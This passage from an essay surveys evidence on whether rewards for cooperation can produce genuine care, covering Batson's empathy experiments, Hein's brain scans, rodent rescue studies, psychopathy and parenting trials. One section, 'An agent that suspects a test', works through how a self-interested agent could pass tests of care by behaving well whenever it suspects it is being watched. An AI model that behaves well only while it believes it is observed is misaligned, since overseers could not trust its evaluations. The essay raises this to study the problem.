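A pill that removed her distress without helping Ben would solve that problem. Whether she takes it matters less than what she does afterwards, because a caring person might well take it to keep a clear head. If she feels calm, knows he is still miserable and comforts him anyway, she isn't doing it to relieve her own distress. The friend should give her the pill for only a day. If Byrnes is right that her distress at Ben's pain helps maintain her wish to help, a long course could destroy the care the friend was trying to measure.

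An over-generalised habit could pass all six tests, at least for a while. The friend can wait several weeks to see whether it fades, or change what helps Ben. Batson and Shaw describe motivation as directed at a goal only if a person looks for another way to reach the goal when the usual one is blocked. Suppose kind words now make Ben feel worse, and he would prefer a walk. Ana would have a reason to suggest one if she wanted him to feel better, but not if she only had a habit of speaking kindly.

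The table compares four versions of Ana. In the first row, using the tray still rewards her. From the third row on, her treatment of Ben no longer affects her meals, and nobody will learn how she treats him. For the Ana who cares, w is large enough to outweigh the trouble.

| Situation | Selfish planner | Over-generalised habit | Seeks relief from own distress | Cares about Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
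| The tray still works | Comforts him | Comforts him | Comforts him | Comforts him |
| The last meal is over, but workmates are watching | Comforts him | Comforts him | Comforts him | Comforts him |
| The last meal is over and nobody will ever know | Leaves | Comforts him | Comforts him | Comforts him |
| Ana can make Ben pull whatever his mood | Ignores his mood | Comforts him, but less each week | Comforts him or sends him out of sight | Comforts him |
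| Ben can never pull again | Leaves | Comforts him, but less each week | Comforts him | Comforts him |
| Ana can easily leave and forget about him | Leaves | Comforts him, but less each week | Leaves | Comforts him |
| A pill would end her distress | Leaves without it | Comforts him, but less each week | Takes it and leaves | Comforts him, with or without it |
| Kind words now make him worse | Leaves | Says them anyway | Does whatever ends her distress soonest | Tries something else |

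No single row separates all four. The last three rows together nearly do, but only if Ana believes what the friend tells her about each situation.

### Elaine and the electric shocks

C. Daniel Batson, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, built a long research programme on this kind of test. His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that feeling empathy for someone in need produces a wish to relieve that need as an end in itself. He defines empathy as warm feelings towards the other person, such as sympathy and tenderness, and distinguishes it from personal distress, which is feeling alarmed or upset oneself.

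Different motives make different actions worthwhile. Someone who wants praise for helping has to try to help, though a failed attempt may be enough. Someone afraid of blame can help, let another person do it, or find a good excuse. Someone who wants to relieve their own distress can leave, or stay until anyone helps the victim. Someone who wants the victim to be better off gains nothing from an excuse, an escape, or a failed attempt.

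In 1981, Batson and four colleagues tested whether people help out of care or to relieve their own distress. They had 44 female students watch a young woman called Elaine react badly to electric shocks on what looked like closed-circuit television. Elaine was really an actress on tape. After two rounds, the experimenter asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. If they refused, some students could leave, while others would have to keep watching. To vary empathy, the experimenters gave each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with values and interests either much like the student's own or quite different.

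A second experiment, with 48 students, varied the feelings more directly. Each student took a placebo capsule. Some expected it to make them feel warm and sensitive, so they attributed their tender feelings to the capsule and thought Elaine had mainly upset them. Others expected it to make them uneasy, so they thought their response to Elaine was mainly empathy. The percentages show how many students offered to take the shocks.

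| What students felt or believed | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine was unlike them | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine was like them | 91% | 82% |
| Mainly distress | 33% | 75% |
| Mainly empathy | 83% | 58% |

When leaving was easy, most students with little empathy left. Most students with more empathy offered to help whether or not leaving was easy. If they had only been trying to end their own discomfort, fewer of them should have offered when leaving was easy.

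The groups were small. The 18% is two students out of eleven, and the drop from 83% to 58% in the last row is a difference of three students. But Batson and Shaw count more than half a dozen experiments with this design, and report that easy escape reduced helping only when distress outweighed empathy.

People who leave the room still remember Elaine, so a later pair of experiments varied how easily people expected to be able to put the victim out of their minds. People with strong empathy still helped more than others when they expected to forget, which is about as close as anyone has come to testing the pill.

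### Excuses, secrecy and a hard exam

Students who stayed to help might have been avoiding guilt or blame. In 1986, Jim Fultz, Batson and others therefore gave female students the chance to spend time with a lonely young woman. Some believed the experimenter and the woman would know if they refused, while others believed no one would. Students who felt more empathy offered more help, even when they thought a refusal would stay secret.

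These experiments had too few participants to be very reliable. McAuliffe later ran a much larger, preregistered repeat of the second one, with the plan fixed in advance, and it partly succeeded. People who endorsed a principle of caring for the needy seemed to help out of real concern, while people who liked to display their morality seemed to want to avoid disapproval. It remained unclear when asking people to imagine another person's feelings makes them more helpful, and whether the original findings apply much beyond female undergraduates of the 1980s.

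People can also blame themselves for refusing to help when nobody else knows, so Batson's group gave some of them an excuse. In one experiment, students saw a pledge form showing that either five or two of the seven people already asked had agreed to help. Students with little empathy helped less when they saw that most others had refused, but those with a lot of empathy did not.

In a cleverer version of the experiment, volunteers could spare a victim by taking the shocks themselves, but only if they passed a qualifying test. Anyone who just wanted a clear conscience could volunteer and then fail on purpose, and nobody would blame them if most people failed the test. Students with little empathy did worse when they believed the test was hard, while those with strong empathy did better.

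The group also checked whether empathic people want to be the ones who help. Some students expected to save another person from shocks, then learned that they wouldn't get the chance. If they had wanted the satisfaction of helping, this should have disappointed them even when the other person was no longer going to be shocked. Students with strong empathy felt better when the threat was gone, whether or not they had removed it themselves. Likewise, if Ana cares about Ben, she should feel better when his sister helps him before she can.

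### Sadness, joy and oneness

Social psychologist Robert Cialdini proposed that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. In 1987 his group gave some participants a fake drug and told them it would temporarily keep their mood from changing, so helping couldn't improve it. Those with strong empathy then helped less, as expected if they had been helping to feel better.

Batson and Shaw reply that something in the procedure may have distracted people from the victim. They prefer to tell participants that a mood-lifting experience is coming whether or not they help. In two such experiments, Batson's group found that people with strong empathy still helped. Mark Schaller and Cialdini ran a similar experiment and claimed support for the sadness explanation, but conceded that the support was weak. Batson and Shaw think that explanation is probably wrong, but say they could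 be mistaken.

Kyle Smith and colleagues suggested a subtler reward, the joy of seeing the victim recover, which is close to what a circuit like Sympathy Reward would provide. To test this, Batson's group let people choose between hearing a second interview with a person in need and hearing one with somebody else. The group told them that the person in need had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of being much better by then. Someone seeking shared joy should choose to hear from that person more often as the odds improve. People with strong empathy wanted to hear from the person more than others did, but their interest didn't rise steadily with the odds. They seemed to want to know how the person was, even when the news would probably be bad.

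Cialdini later granted that Batson had good evidence, but raised a different objection. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues argue that closeness and imagining another's feelings make people see part of themselves in the other person. If so, helping that person is partly helping oneself. They call this feeling oneness and measured it with two questions. One asked people to choose among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and the other asked how readily they would use the word "we".

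In the first of three studies, 90 students thought about a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, and imagined that this person had just lost their flat. They chose what help they would give, from nothing to letting the person live with them rent-free. Willingness to help correlated 0.45 with empathy and 0.76 with oneness. Once the researchers took oneness into account, empathy no longer predicted help. Oneness explained 30% of the variation in willingness to help beyond what empathy explained, while empathy explained 0.36% beyond what oneness explained. In a second study, where the person had died and left two children, these figures were 10.4% and 1.4%. A third study, with needs that ranged from finding a telephone to raising the orphaned children, gave a similar result.

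These students only imagined helping, and they rated their empathy after choosing how much help to give. The measure of oneness also overlaps heavily with ordinary closeness, and hardly anyone offers a near stranger a free home, so it isn't surprising that the measure's question about "we" predicts who is offered one.

More importantly, oneness may be compatible with care. Cialdini and colleagues say that people don't confuse their bodies or circumstances with someone else's. Someone who feels at one with a friend doesn't feel pain in their own toe when the friend stubs one. The philosopher Joshua May argues that the merging explanation fails on conceptual grounds, regardless of the experimental results. Ana's case shows one difficulty with it. If she literally thought she was Ben, she would expect his breakfast to fill her stomach. If she knows they are two people and wants him to eat because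 he feels like part of her, she still wants someone else to eat. Oneness could be why w is high in the formula, and her concern for Ben would then count as care by the test of cutting every path. This resembles Millidge's idea that concern for others grows out of overlapping concepts of self and other, though Cialdini's group takes the overlap as evidence against altruism.

Batson doubted that people really merge themselves with others, and in 1997 he and his colleagues reported experiments in which merging did not explain why people helped. Cialdini's group replied in *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping?* that these experiments had not properly measured the selfish motives that might explain the helping, or controlled for all of them at once. After analyzing new data and reanalyzing old data, they concluded that empathy alone produces superficial help at best.

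The objection that an experiment must remove all the selfish motives together applies to Batson's whole programme. He ruled out avoiding blame as the motive for helping in one setting, relieving sadness in another and sharing joy in a third. But people could have helped to avoid blame in the setting where he had dealt with sadness, and to relieve sadness in the setting where he had dealt with blame. A sceptic could raise this objection after any number of experiments, but it becomes less convincing as they accumulate, because the selfish motive would have to change each time to whichever one the experimenters had left in place. Batson's evidence makes it likely that some adults sometimes want a stranger to be better off for the stranger's own sake, but it doesn't show where that concern came from.

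### The same generosity from different motives

Brain scans might distinguish between two motives that lead to the same behavior. Grit Hein, Ernst Fehr and other researchers tried this in an experiment published in Science in 2016. Each participant met two partners, who worked for the experimenters. In the empathy group, the participant repeatedly watched one partner receive painful shocks. In the reciprocity group, one partner repeatedly gave up money to save the participant from shocks. All participants received the same number of painful shocks. The second partner in each group did nothing special and served as a comparison.

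Participants then lay in a scanner and chose whether to keep more money for themselves or give some up so that one of the partners got more. Both experiences made people more generous to the special partner than to the comparison partner, and by about the same amount. A statistical test gave an 84% probability that the two increases were equal.

Which brain regions were active didn't reveal the motive either, because the same three were active in both groups: the anterior cingulate cortex, the anterior insula and the ventral striatum, which is involved in reward. The groups differed in how activity in one region seemed to influence activity in another. After the reciprocity experience, the insula had a strong positive influence on the striatum. After the empathy experience, that influence was slightly negative, much as it was when people gave to the comparison partner.

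Hein and her colleagues trained a computer program on these measures of influence for every participant except one, then used it to predict which experience the remaining participant had had. The predictions were right 68.4% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Using only the three most useful of the seven measures raised this to 77%, but the researchers chose the number of measures that worked best, so 68.4% is the safer figure. Predictions based on the amount of activity in the regions were right 55.2% of the time, which could easily be luck, and those based on the increase in generosity were right 41% of the time.

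Conduct was slightly useful. When the researchers added how often each person gave to the comparison partner, the program reached 64.2% from conduct alone, compared with 83% from connectivity with the corresponding addition.

This analysis included only 34 participants, and even the better figures are far too low to judge whether a particular person cares. The program also learned to recognise what had happened to people in the laboratory, which the researchers take as a sign of their motive. That is reasonable, but watching someone suffer and being spared pain may affect the brain differently for other reasons. Returning a partner's kindness also isn't the same as instrumental cooperation. Participants who liked the helpful partner more had a stronger influence from insula to striatum (a correlation of 0.59), so some of them may have come to care about the person who had spared them pain.

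One result bears on whether receiving help can create concern for others. The researchers split people into a more generous half and a more selfish half, based on how they treated the comparison partner. Help from a partner made only the generous half give more, whereas seeing a partner suffer made only the selfish half give more. Receiving help therefore seemed to affect people who were already inclined to be kind. But each subgroup had only seven to nine people, so this result is tentative and needs to be repeated.

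### An agent that suspects a test

All the tests in the table depend on what Ana believes. If she suspects that the last meal isn't the last, or that somebody is watching, she can behave exactly like someone who cares simply because she thinks she might still benefit.

It doesn't take much suspicion. Suppose comforting Ben costs 0.3, and Ana thinks there is a probability p that the situation is a test. If she passes, she keeps a partnership worth V in future food. With a w of 0, she still comforts Ben if

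p × V > 0.3.

A suspicion of just over 3% is enough if the partnership is worth ten meals, and 0.3% is enough if it is worth a hundred. The more she stands to gain from other people's trust, the harder it is to design a test that a selfish planner would fail. If a friend runs the test to decide whether to trust her, the prospect of that trust gives her a selfish reason to pass.

Repeating the test is of limited help. Suppose the friend initially thinks Ana is equally likely to care or to be a suspicious planner, and that a caring Ana always passes while a suspicious planner passes 90% of the time. After one pass, the probability that she cares rises from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.9), or about 53%. Ten passes would raise it to about 74% if the planner's suspicions varied independently from test to test. But a planner who has worked out what the friend is doing will tend to pass all ten, so the last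 nine add almost nothing. If the planner suspected nothing and passed only 5% of the time, a single pass would raise the probability that Ana cares from 50% to about 95%.

How someone acts when surprised is better evidence of care than repeated good behavior in familiar situations, because people do let their guard down. Few people who cooperate only for reward have the patience to sit with an injured workmate for years on the off chance that someone is checking. If an agent never tires and always considers who might be watching, the friend needs a different kind of evidence.

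The friend could look at Ana's history to find out whether her rewards ever depended on how Ben really felt. But that history alone can't show whether she cares about him, because people disagree about whether months of food rewards can produce care, and those who are sure of opposite answers will interpret the same record differently.

A more direct test is to examine how Ana makes the decision. She has an estimate of how miserable Ben is and another of how likely anyone is to find out. If an investigator could change only the second, a planner would change her mind about comforting him, but a caring Ana would not. Changing only her estimate of his misery should affect a caring Ana's decision even when she is certain that nobody is watching. Experimenters can try to change people's estimates only by telling them things, which a suspicious person may not believe. Changing the estimates directly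 would require knowing where the brain keeps them, and the scans in Hein's experiment are much too coarse to show that.

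## Evidence from animals and from people with weak empathy

Researchers can't silence the part of a person's brain that registers someone else's misery, or raise a person from birth away from a particular group, to see how this changes the way they treat others. But they have done comparable experiments on laboratory animals. Some people also respond weakly to others' distress but still learn from ordinary rewards. Both kinds of evidence can help separate what reward teaches from what a response to others' feelings adds.

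### Milk without affection

In the 1950s, most psychologists thought that a baby came to love its mother because she fed it. This explanation resembles Ana's story, with milk as the reward instead of the tray. Harlow (1958), in *The Nature of Love*, raised an objection much like Byrnes's. Experimenters had often shown that almost anything paired with food becomes attractive, and that the attraction fades fairly quickly when the food stops. But affection for a mother lasts long after she stops feeding her child.

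Harlow took eight newborn rhesus monkeys from their mothers and gave each two artificial mothers. One was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth, and the other was bare wire mesh. Both were warm. Four infants got their milk from the cloth mother and four from the wire one. Over 165 days, both groups spent far more time on the cloth mother. The infants that fed from the wire mother became less interested in it as they grew, although they had by then fed from it many more times.

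Harlow's other tests make it unlikely that these infants were fond of the wire mother too and simply liked cloth better. When a moving toy bear frightened the infants, they ran to the cloth mother, whichever mother had fed them. In a strange room, the cloth mother's presence halved their signs of distress, while the wire mother's presence didn't help. Harlow also let the first four infants open a small door to look at different things, and they opened it no more often to see the wire mother than to see an empty box. Four other monkeys grew up with neither mother until they were 250 days old and already eating solid food, when Harlow gave them both. After a day or two of terror they began to explore, and within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth mother, who had never fed them.

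The attachment also lasted. Harlow took the mothers away after about five and a half months, and the infants' response to the cloth mother hardly weakened over the next 185 days. The infants still saw it in occasional tests, though, and could usually cling to it, so the reward had become rare but had not stopped.

These results count against the idea that food builds lasting bonds. They are much weaker evidence about concern for another's welfare, because the cloth mother was a block of wood with no welfare. The infants wanted the comfort of touching it, and they bit and tore its cover as they played. Harlow later found that females raised without real mothers or companions often ignored or attacked their own babies. An innate reward for soft contact had given them a strong attachment, but it hadn't been enough to make them care for their young.

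### Freeing a trapped companion

In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) tested for concern in rats by shutting one in a narrow plastic tube while its cagemate roamed around it. The free rat could tip the door open from outside, but the researchers neither trained it to do so nor rewarded it with food. By the end of 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 free rats were regularly releasing their cagemates, usually within minutes. In the comparison groups, the tube was empty or held a toy, and some rats also had a cagemate loose behind a screen. Only 5 of those 40 rats regularly opened the tube.

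Other rats could open two tubes, one with a cagemate inside and one with five chocolate chips. They opened both about equally quickly. On average, they ate 3.5 chips and left the rest to the cagemate, whereas rats with no cagemate present ate 4.8.

The rats had not learned to release others for food, so something else must have rewarded them. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues concluded that the free rat wanted to end distress, but left open whether this was the trapped rat's distress or its own. The free rat might instead have wanted company. To test this, they changed the exit for nine rats that had already learned to open the tube, so that the trapped rat came out into a separate arena. The nine kept opening the tube for weeks when it held a cagemate, and gradually stopped when it was empty.

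The psychologist Alan Silberberg and his colleagues disputed this in 2014, pointing out that the nine rats had learned to open the tube when doing so still brought company. In Silberberg's experiments, rats that started with the separate exit never learned to open the tube. Experienced rats kept touching the door even when this released nobody, and trapped rats often went back into the tube after getting out, which would be surprising if they found it very unpleasant. Silberberg thought that a trapped rat leaves at first because the tube is new and frightening, and that once this fear wears off, both rats are mainly looking for company.

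Related experiments also found motives other than care. Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues found that rats preferred releasing a rat from a pool of water to releasing one that was already dry, but attributed this to the released rat's company and an attraction to the pool. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice* attributes mouse rescues to interest in the tube. Habit also plays a part. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* reports that rats that had freed others kept opening the box when it was empty, much like the over-generalised Ana who keeps saying kind words. But habit can't explain everything. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) trained rats to open the door beforehand, but they still opened it sooner and more often for a cagemate than for an empty tube.

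The best reply to Silberberg is *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior* (Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues, January 2026). Released rats left through a separate exit from the first day, so the rats that opened the tube had never learned that doing so brought company. Five of eight rats regularly released a cagemate, and four of eight released a stranger of an unfamiliar strain. None of the eight rats with an empty tube learned to open it. In a larger group, 31 of 56 became regular helpers. The more often a rat had released another, the more likely it was to do so again, so the release itself seems to have been rewarding. The rats could still see and smell each other through a perforated divider, but opening the tube increased the distance between them, so it seems unlikely that they opened it for company.

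It isn't clear why these rats learned what Silberberg's did not. His rats touched a door at the front to open one at the back, and they may have found it harder to connect the touch with the escape.

The brain evidence also separates helping from sociability to some extent. The nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum important for reward, is usually active when rats free a cagemate they can then join. Ruzal and colleagues found that, with the separate exit, it was no more active than in undisturbed rats. Silencing it made rats less friendly but didn't stop them from helping. Hazani, Breton and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Individual Variability in Rat Helping Behavior* by inhibiting neurons that release oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Still, the rats that helped in their experiments had been friendlier to their cagemates beforehand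 than the roughly 30% that never helped. A rat can apparently help without expecting company, but sociable rats are more likely to help.

### A sedative and some chocolate

If a rat frees its trapped cagemate because the cagemate's distress upsets it, a drug that calms the free rat should make it less helpful but no less interested in food. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues, 2016) tested this with midazolam, a sedative that relieves anxiety. Each rat had an injection before every session, and a tube held either its cagemate or five chocolate chips. The table gives the average number of days, out of 12, on which rats opened the tube.

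| Injection | Cagemate in the tube (16 rats per group) | Chocolate in the tube (8 rats per group) |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Low dose | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| High dose | 1.0 | 5.0 |

On the high dose, rats almost stopped freeing their cagemates but could still open a tube for chocolate. So they remained capable of the task and still responded to ordinary reward, but they responded much less to another rat's trouble. The chocolate results are puzzling, though, because rats without the drug rarely opened the tube for it. The sedative may have made the door less frightening or the chocolate more tempting, so it probably did more than remove sympathy.

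The drug also removed the signs that rats found helping rewarding. After opening the tube, rats that had no injection opened it again the next day in 78 of 81 cases, compared with 4 of 14 for rats on the high dose.

These rats behave like the version of Ana who comforts Ben only to relieve her own distress, and stops once a pill has calmed her. But they received the drug from the first session, before they had learned to help. On Byrnes's account, even an animal capable of real concern would fail to learn under those conditions, because its cagemate's distress would no longer be punishing and the cagemate's escape would bring little reward. A better test would be to sedate rats only after they had become reliable helpers. If they still opened the tube while calm, relief from their own distress would be a poor explanation for their helping.

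People's response to another's pain also seems to depend on systems that handle their own pain. The National Academies' workshop summary *Unraveling the Neurobiology of Empathy and Compassion* (2025) includes an example from Claus Lamm, whose team gave people a pill that they wrongly believed was a painkiller. The pill reduced both their own pain and their empathy for someone else's, and a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids cancelled the effect.

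More distress doesn't always lead to more help, though. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues also measured a stress hormone in rats that had spent 40 minutes beside a cagemate they could not release. When these rats later got the chance to help, those with the largest rise in the hormone were the slowest. The rise accounted for about half of the variation in speed. Like the distressed students in Batson's experiments, a very upset rat may be too occupied with its own distress to help.

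### What a neighbour's pain is worth

Helping a trapped rat takes a little effort, but in some experiments rats had to give up food to help another rat. Decety, Norman and colleagues (2012), in *A neurobehavioral evolutionary perspective on the mechanisms underlying empathy*, describe a 1959 experiment in which Russell Church taught rats to press a lever for food. The rats stopped pressing when each press also shocked a neighboring rat.

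Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, let rats choose between two levers that each produced one sugar pellet, one of which was harder to press. Once a rat had shown which lever it preferred, the researchers made that lever also shock a neighbouring rat. As a group, the 24 rats then used it less. In a control condition, the neighbours received the same shocks whichever lever the rat pressed, and the preference did not change. The sight of a neighbour in pain was the same in both conditions, so the rats were responding to what their own presses did.

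Other rats had to give up food to spare a neighbour a shock. On average, they moved away from the harmful lever when it gave two pellets and the harmless one gave one, but not when the harmful lever gave three.

Individual rats differed widely from the averages. Only nine of the 24 changed their preference enough to rule out chance when tested individually. The experimenters later made whichever lever a rat had come to neglect deliver three pellets, and the indifferent rats changed levers as readily as the others. They could therefore learn from food, even though their neighbour's pain had little effect on their choices.

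Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues reduced rats' avoidance of harm to others by silencing the anterior cingulate cortex, one of the regions that Hein's team found active when people gave money to a partner. Silencing it didn't seem to make rats worse at switching levers for food, but only 13 rats took part in that comparison. *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex* separates the two kinds of learning more clearly. Silencing the region made rats freeze less when they saw another rat receive a shock, but they froze as much as before at a signal they had learned to fear.

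This is good evidence that a response to others' pain has some mechanism of its own, but it doesn't settle whether that mechanism is innate. Before the lever experiment, every rat had felt a few shocks itself. A separate group of 14 rats without this experience did not shift significantly away from the harmful lever, although two of them did avoid it. Millidge, Heyes and Byrnes would all expect this. Millidge and Heyes think an animal learns what another's pain means partly from its own, and Byrnes's circuit relies on a predictor that has learned from the animal's own distress.

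If the response is simple spillover, it should weaken a little each time a neighbour gets a shock and the rat feels nothing, whereas an innate reward should sustain it. The lever experiment ran for only three days after the shocks began. The difference between rats with and without experience of shock was clearest on the first of those days, which might mean the response was fading, but three days are too few to tell.

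### Learning whom to help

Rats are selective about which trapped rats they free. *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments in which the free rats were white and the trapped rats were either white or from a black-and-white strain. After the door opened, the two rats shared the arena.

| Experience of the free white rat | Trapped rat | Rats that became regular helpers |
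|---|---|---|
| Lives with a white rat | Its cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| Lives with a white rat | White stranger | 10 of 12 |
| Has never met a black-and-white rat | Black-and-white stranger | 4 of 16 |
| Lives with a black-and-white rat | Its cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Once lived with a black-and-white rat for two weeks | Black-and-white stranger | 8 of 12 |
| Grew up from birth among black-and-white rats | Black-and-white stranger | 5 of 8 |
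| Grew up from birth among black-and-white rats | White stranger | 1 of 8 |

After living with one black-and-white rat for two weeks, most white rats helped strangers of that strain. White rats that had grown up with the other strain did not help other white rats, so rats seem to learn from experience which animals to help, rather than being born with a preference for those that look or smell like themselves.

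That supports those who stress learning, and Byrnes can accept it too, since he thinks good experiences with someone turn that individual into a friend. But it isn't evidence that rewarded cooperation creates concern, because the cagemates had no joint task and didn't depend on each other for food. They shared warmth, touch and play, which may all be innately rewarding.

The experiment by Ruzal and colleagues makes the table harder to interpret. When the freed rat had a separate exit, rats released strangers of an unfamiliar strain about as often as cagemates, though less consistently. In the older experiment, a rat that released a stranger then had to share the arena with it, and the two often fought. Some of the apparent indifference to strangers may therefore have been reluctance to let a possible enemy out. *In search of prosociality in rodents*, a review of 80 studies, mentions one in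 which adolescent rats released outsiders as well as members of their own group, while adults were selective. Perhaps the initial response is broad and rats learn to restrict it, as Millidge suggests people do.

Recent work on mice has the same problem of interpretation. *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics* reports that mice interact with the mouths of unconscious companions in a way that helps wake them. This looks like first aid, but *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior* objects that an urge to investigate another mouse could be enough to cause the contact. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, note that rescuers may also be trying to stop an alarming experience or prepare for a threat.

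### Another person's relief as a reward

People can learn from someone else's relief much as rats do. In a 1971 experiment by the psychologist Robert Weiss and three colleagues, volunteers watched a person who seemed to be suffering from electric shocks. When a signal came, the volunteer could press a button to give the sufferer a short rest. The volunteers gained nothing else by pressing, but they pressed faster as the trials went on, as people do when they learn a response for an ordinary reward.

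The end of another person's suffering worked as a reward, or at least led to one, which is the effect Byrnes's Sympathy Reward should have. The volunteers sped up during the session even though no benefit followed. If they had valued the sufferer's relief only because kindness had benefited them in the past, that value should have started to decline.

But the participants were adults in a laboratory, and someone was watching them. They may have been pleased to look helpful, or relieved when an unpleasant sight ended. A single session is also too short for people to unlearn much. The experiment supports the claim that adults find another person's relief rewarding, but it does little to explain how they came to find it rewarding.

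### Cooperation without much sympathy

Some people seem to lack most of this reward. Psychopathy is a combination of traits that includes shallow emotion, little guilt, and a readiness to manipulate others. Valeria Gazzola told the National Academies workshop about a brain-scanning study of people with psychopathy. When they watched emotional scenes, brain regions involved in empathy responded less than usual. When the researchers told them to try to empathise, the response increased. They could apparently simulate another person's feelings when asked, but did so less by default.

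If rewarded cooperation were enough to produce care, people with weak empathy should acquire it, because they also live among others who return favours. In economic games, they often treat cooperation as something to use when it suits them. Matthew Gervais and colleagues had students talk in groups of three for ten minutes and then play a prisoner's dilemma once with each partner. Students with more of the callous, manipulative traits of psychopathy defected more, but mainly against partners with whom they had little in common. They cooperated more with people who might be worth knowing. Andreas Mokros and colleagues had offenders with psychopathy play repeatedly against a computer. The offenders cooperated less than a comparison group and earned more as a result.

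However, people with psychopathic traits don't always cooperate when it pays. James Rilling and colleagues found in 2007 that people with higher psychopathy scores were less likely to keep cooperating in a repeated game after both players had cooperated. A patient egoist would not drop a good partner, so these players may have given little weight to the future (a low δ) as well as to their partner's welfare (a low w). Because many people with psychopathic traits are impulsive, their behavior doesn't clearly show what self-interest does without sympathy.

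The results of the games fit Byrnes's view fairly well. People with weak sympathy can learn when to cooperate, and learning this doesn't seem to make them sympathetic. But most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and they compared people whose histories may have differed. For example, someone who grew up without kindness might have had fewer chances to learn that kindness is rewarded.

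### Rewarding callous children for good behaviour

Programmes for parents come closer to an experiment on those histories. Some children with serious behaviour problems also have callous-unemotional traits, meaning they show little guilt or empathy and seem not to care how others feel. Clinicians often teach parents to praise and reward good behaviour and respond to bad behaviour with calm discipline, such as a time-out.

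In 2005 David Hawes and Mark Dadds studied such a programme with boys aged four to eight. Boys with callous traits responded about as well as the others to the reward-based part, but less well to time-outs, which also seemed to upset them less. Like the indifferent rats at the levers, they could learn from ordinary reward.

Eva Kimonis and her colleagues adapted parent-child interaction therapy, in which a therapist coaches the parent while parent and child play, for these children. The adapted version puts more emphasis on warmth, relies more on reward and less on punishment, and adds lessons on recognising and responding to emotions. Georgette Fleming, Kimonis and colleagues compared the two versions in a randomised trial published in 2022, with 43 families of children aged three to seven. With both versions, conduct and empathy improved and callousness fell. The versions did about equally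 well at first, but three months later the improvement in conduct had lasted better with the adapted one.

The trial is encouraging, but every family received some version of the treatment, so it can't show how much the children would have changed without it. Parents also supplied much of the information about callousness, and a parent who is getting on better with a child may describe the child more warmly in every respect.

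A much larger review by Samantha Perlstein and colleagues (2023) combined 60 studies of treatments for disruptive children. Conduct problems fell by roughly one standard deviation during treatment, whether or not the children were callous, although the callous children started and ended with more problems. Callousness itself fell by only 0.09 standard deviations on average, which could be chance. In treatments that involved parents, it fell by about 0.21.

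Even in the more successful treatments, reward therefore changed these children's behavior about five times as much as it changed their callousness. Byrnes would expect such a gap. The smaller change still matters, because he doesn't claim that children's social feelings are fixed. But it is hard to attribute that change to reward for cooperation alone, since these parents were also learning to be warmer. A hug or a delighted smile may work through the innate social rewards Byrnes has in mind, if the child responds to them at least a little.

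Some differences in how children respond to distress appear before they have had much practice at cooperating. Tobias Grossmann told the National Academies workshop that infants begin to pay special attention to fearful faces at around seven months. Those who did so more strongly were more likely to help others later, at 14 months, though this is only a correlation.

### Were psychopaths taught not to care?

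Zarncke suggested that many psychopaths learned to be antisocial in abusive homes, where kindness brought them nothing. If so, their lack of concern would result from the wrong rewards, not from a weak innate response. Studies of twins and adopted children can help distinguish these explanations.

In 2005, Essi Viding and colleagues used teachers' ratings of about 3,700 pairs of seven-year-old twins in England and Wales to estimate how much genes contribute to callousness. Identical twins share practically all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so identical twins should be more alike in any trait that depends on genes. The team estimated that genes accounted for 67% of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest, and found no effect of the environment that twins in the same home share. For antisocial behaviour, they estimated that genes accounted for 81% in children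 who were also callous and 30% in those who were not.

So Zarncke may be largely right about the second group of children, whose bad behaviour has more to do with what has happened to them. Callous children are harder for him to explain. If growing up in an unkind home were the main cause of callousness, twins who share a home should resemble each other whether or not they are identical.

High heritability doesn't exclude learning, however. A difficult child may provoke harsh treatment, and a twin study will count the effects of that treatment as genetic. Parents may also treat two children in one home very differently. Rebecca Waller and colleagues therefore compared the twins within 227 identical pairs. The twin who received harsher and less affectionate parenting tended to be more callous, and genes can't explain a difference between identical twins. But parents might also become colder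 towards a twin who is already more callous.

Adoption studies also help separate the effects of parenting from those of inheritance, because the parents who raise the child did not pass on their genes. Luke Hyde, Waller and colleagues followed 561 adopted children. Those whose biological mothers had a history of severe antisocial behaviour showed more callous behaviour at 27 months, despite having had little or no contact with them. Adoptive mothers who gave more positive reinforcement, such as praise and affection, had less callous children. When this reinforcement was high enough, the inherited risk no longer made a noticeable difference.

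This is the most favourable result here for the view that rewards can teach care. Children who had inherited a risk of callousness did better when their parents rewarded them warmly. But they were toddlers, and a toddler's callousness rating does not show what the child will feel for others as an adult. The reward also came from someone who was visibly pleased with them, and neither the twin studies nor the adoption study compared praise and affection with material rewards. In Warneken and Tomasello's experiment, toddlers who received toys for helping became less willing to help, while those who received praise did not.

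## What artificial agents learn from cooperative rewards

Nobody can list everything that rewards a toddler, so studies of children can't show what praise would teach without the warmth that comes with it. An artificial agent's reward is a line of code, and a programmer can leave other agents out of it altogether. Most designs fit one formula:

reward = own payoff + w × the other agent's payoff or state.

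If the programmer sets w to 0, the agent is rewarded only for its own results. If w is above 0, another agent's results also count directly toward its reward. The programmer can also leave the choice to an outer search, which tries many reward functions over simulated generations and keeps those whose agents do best.

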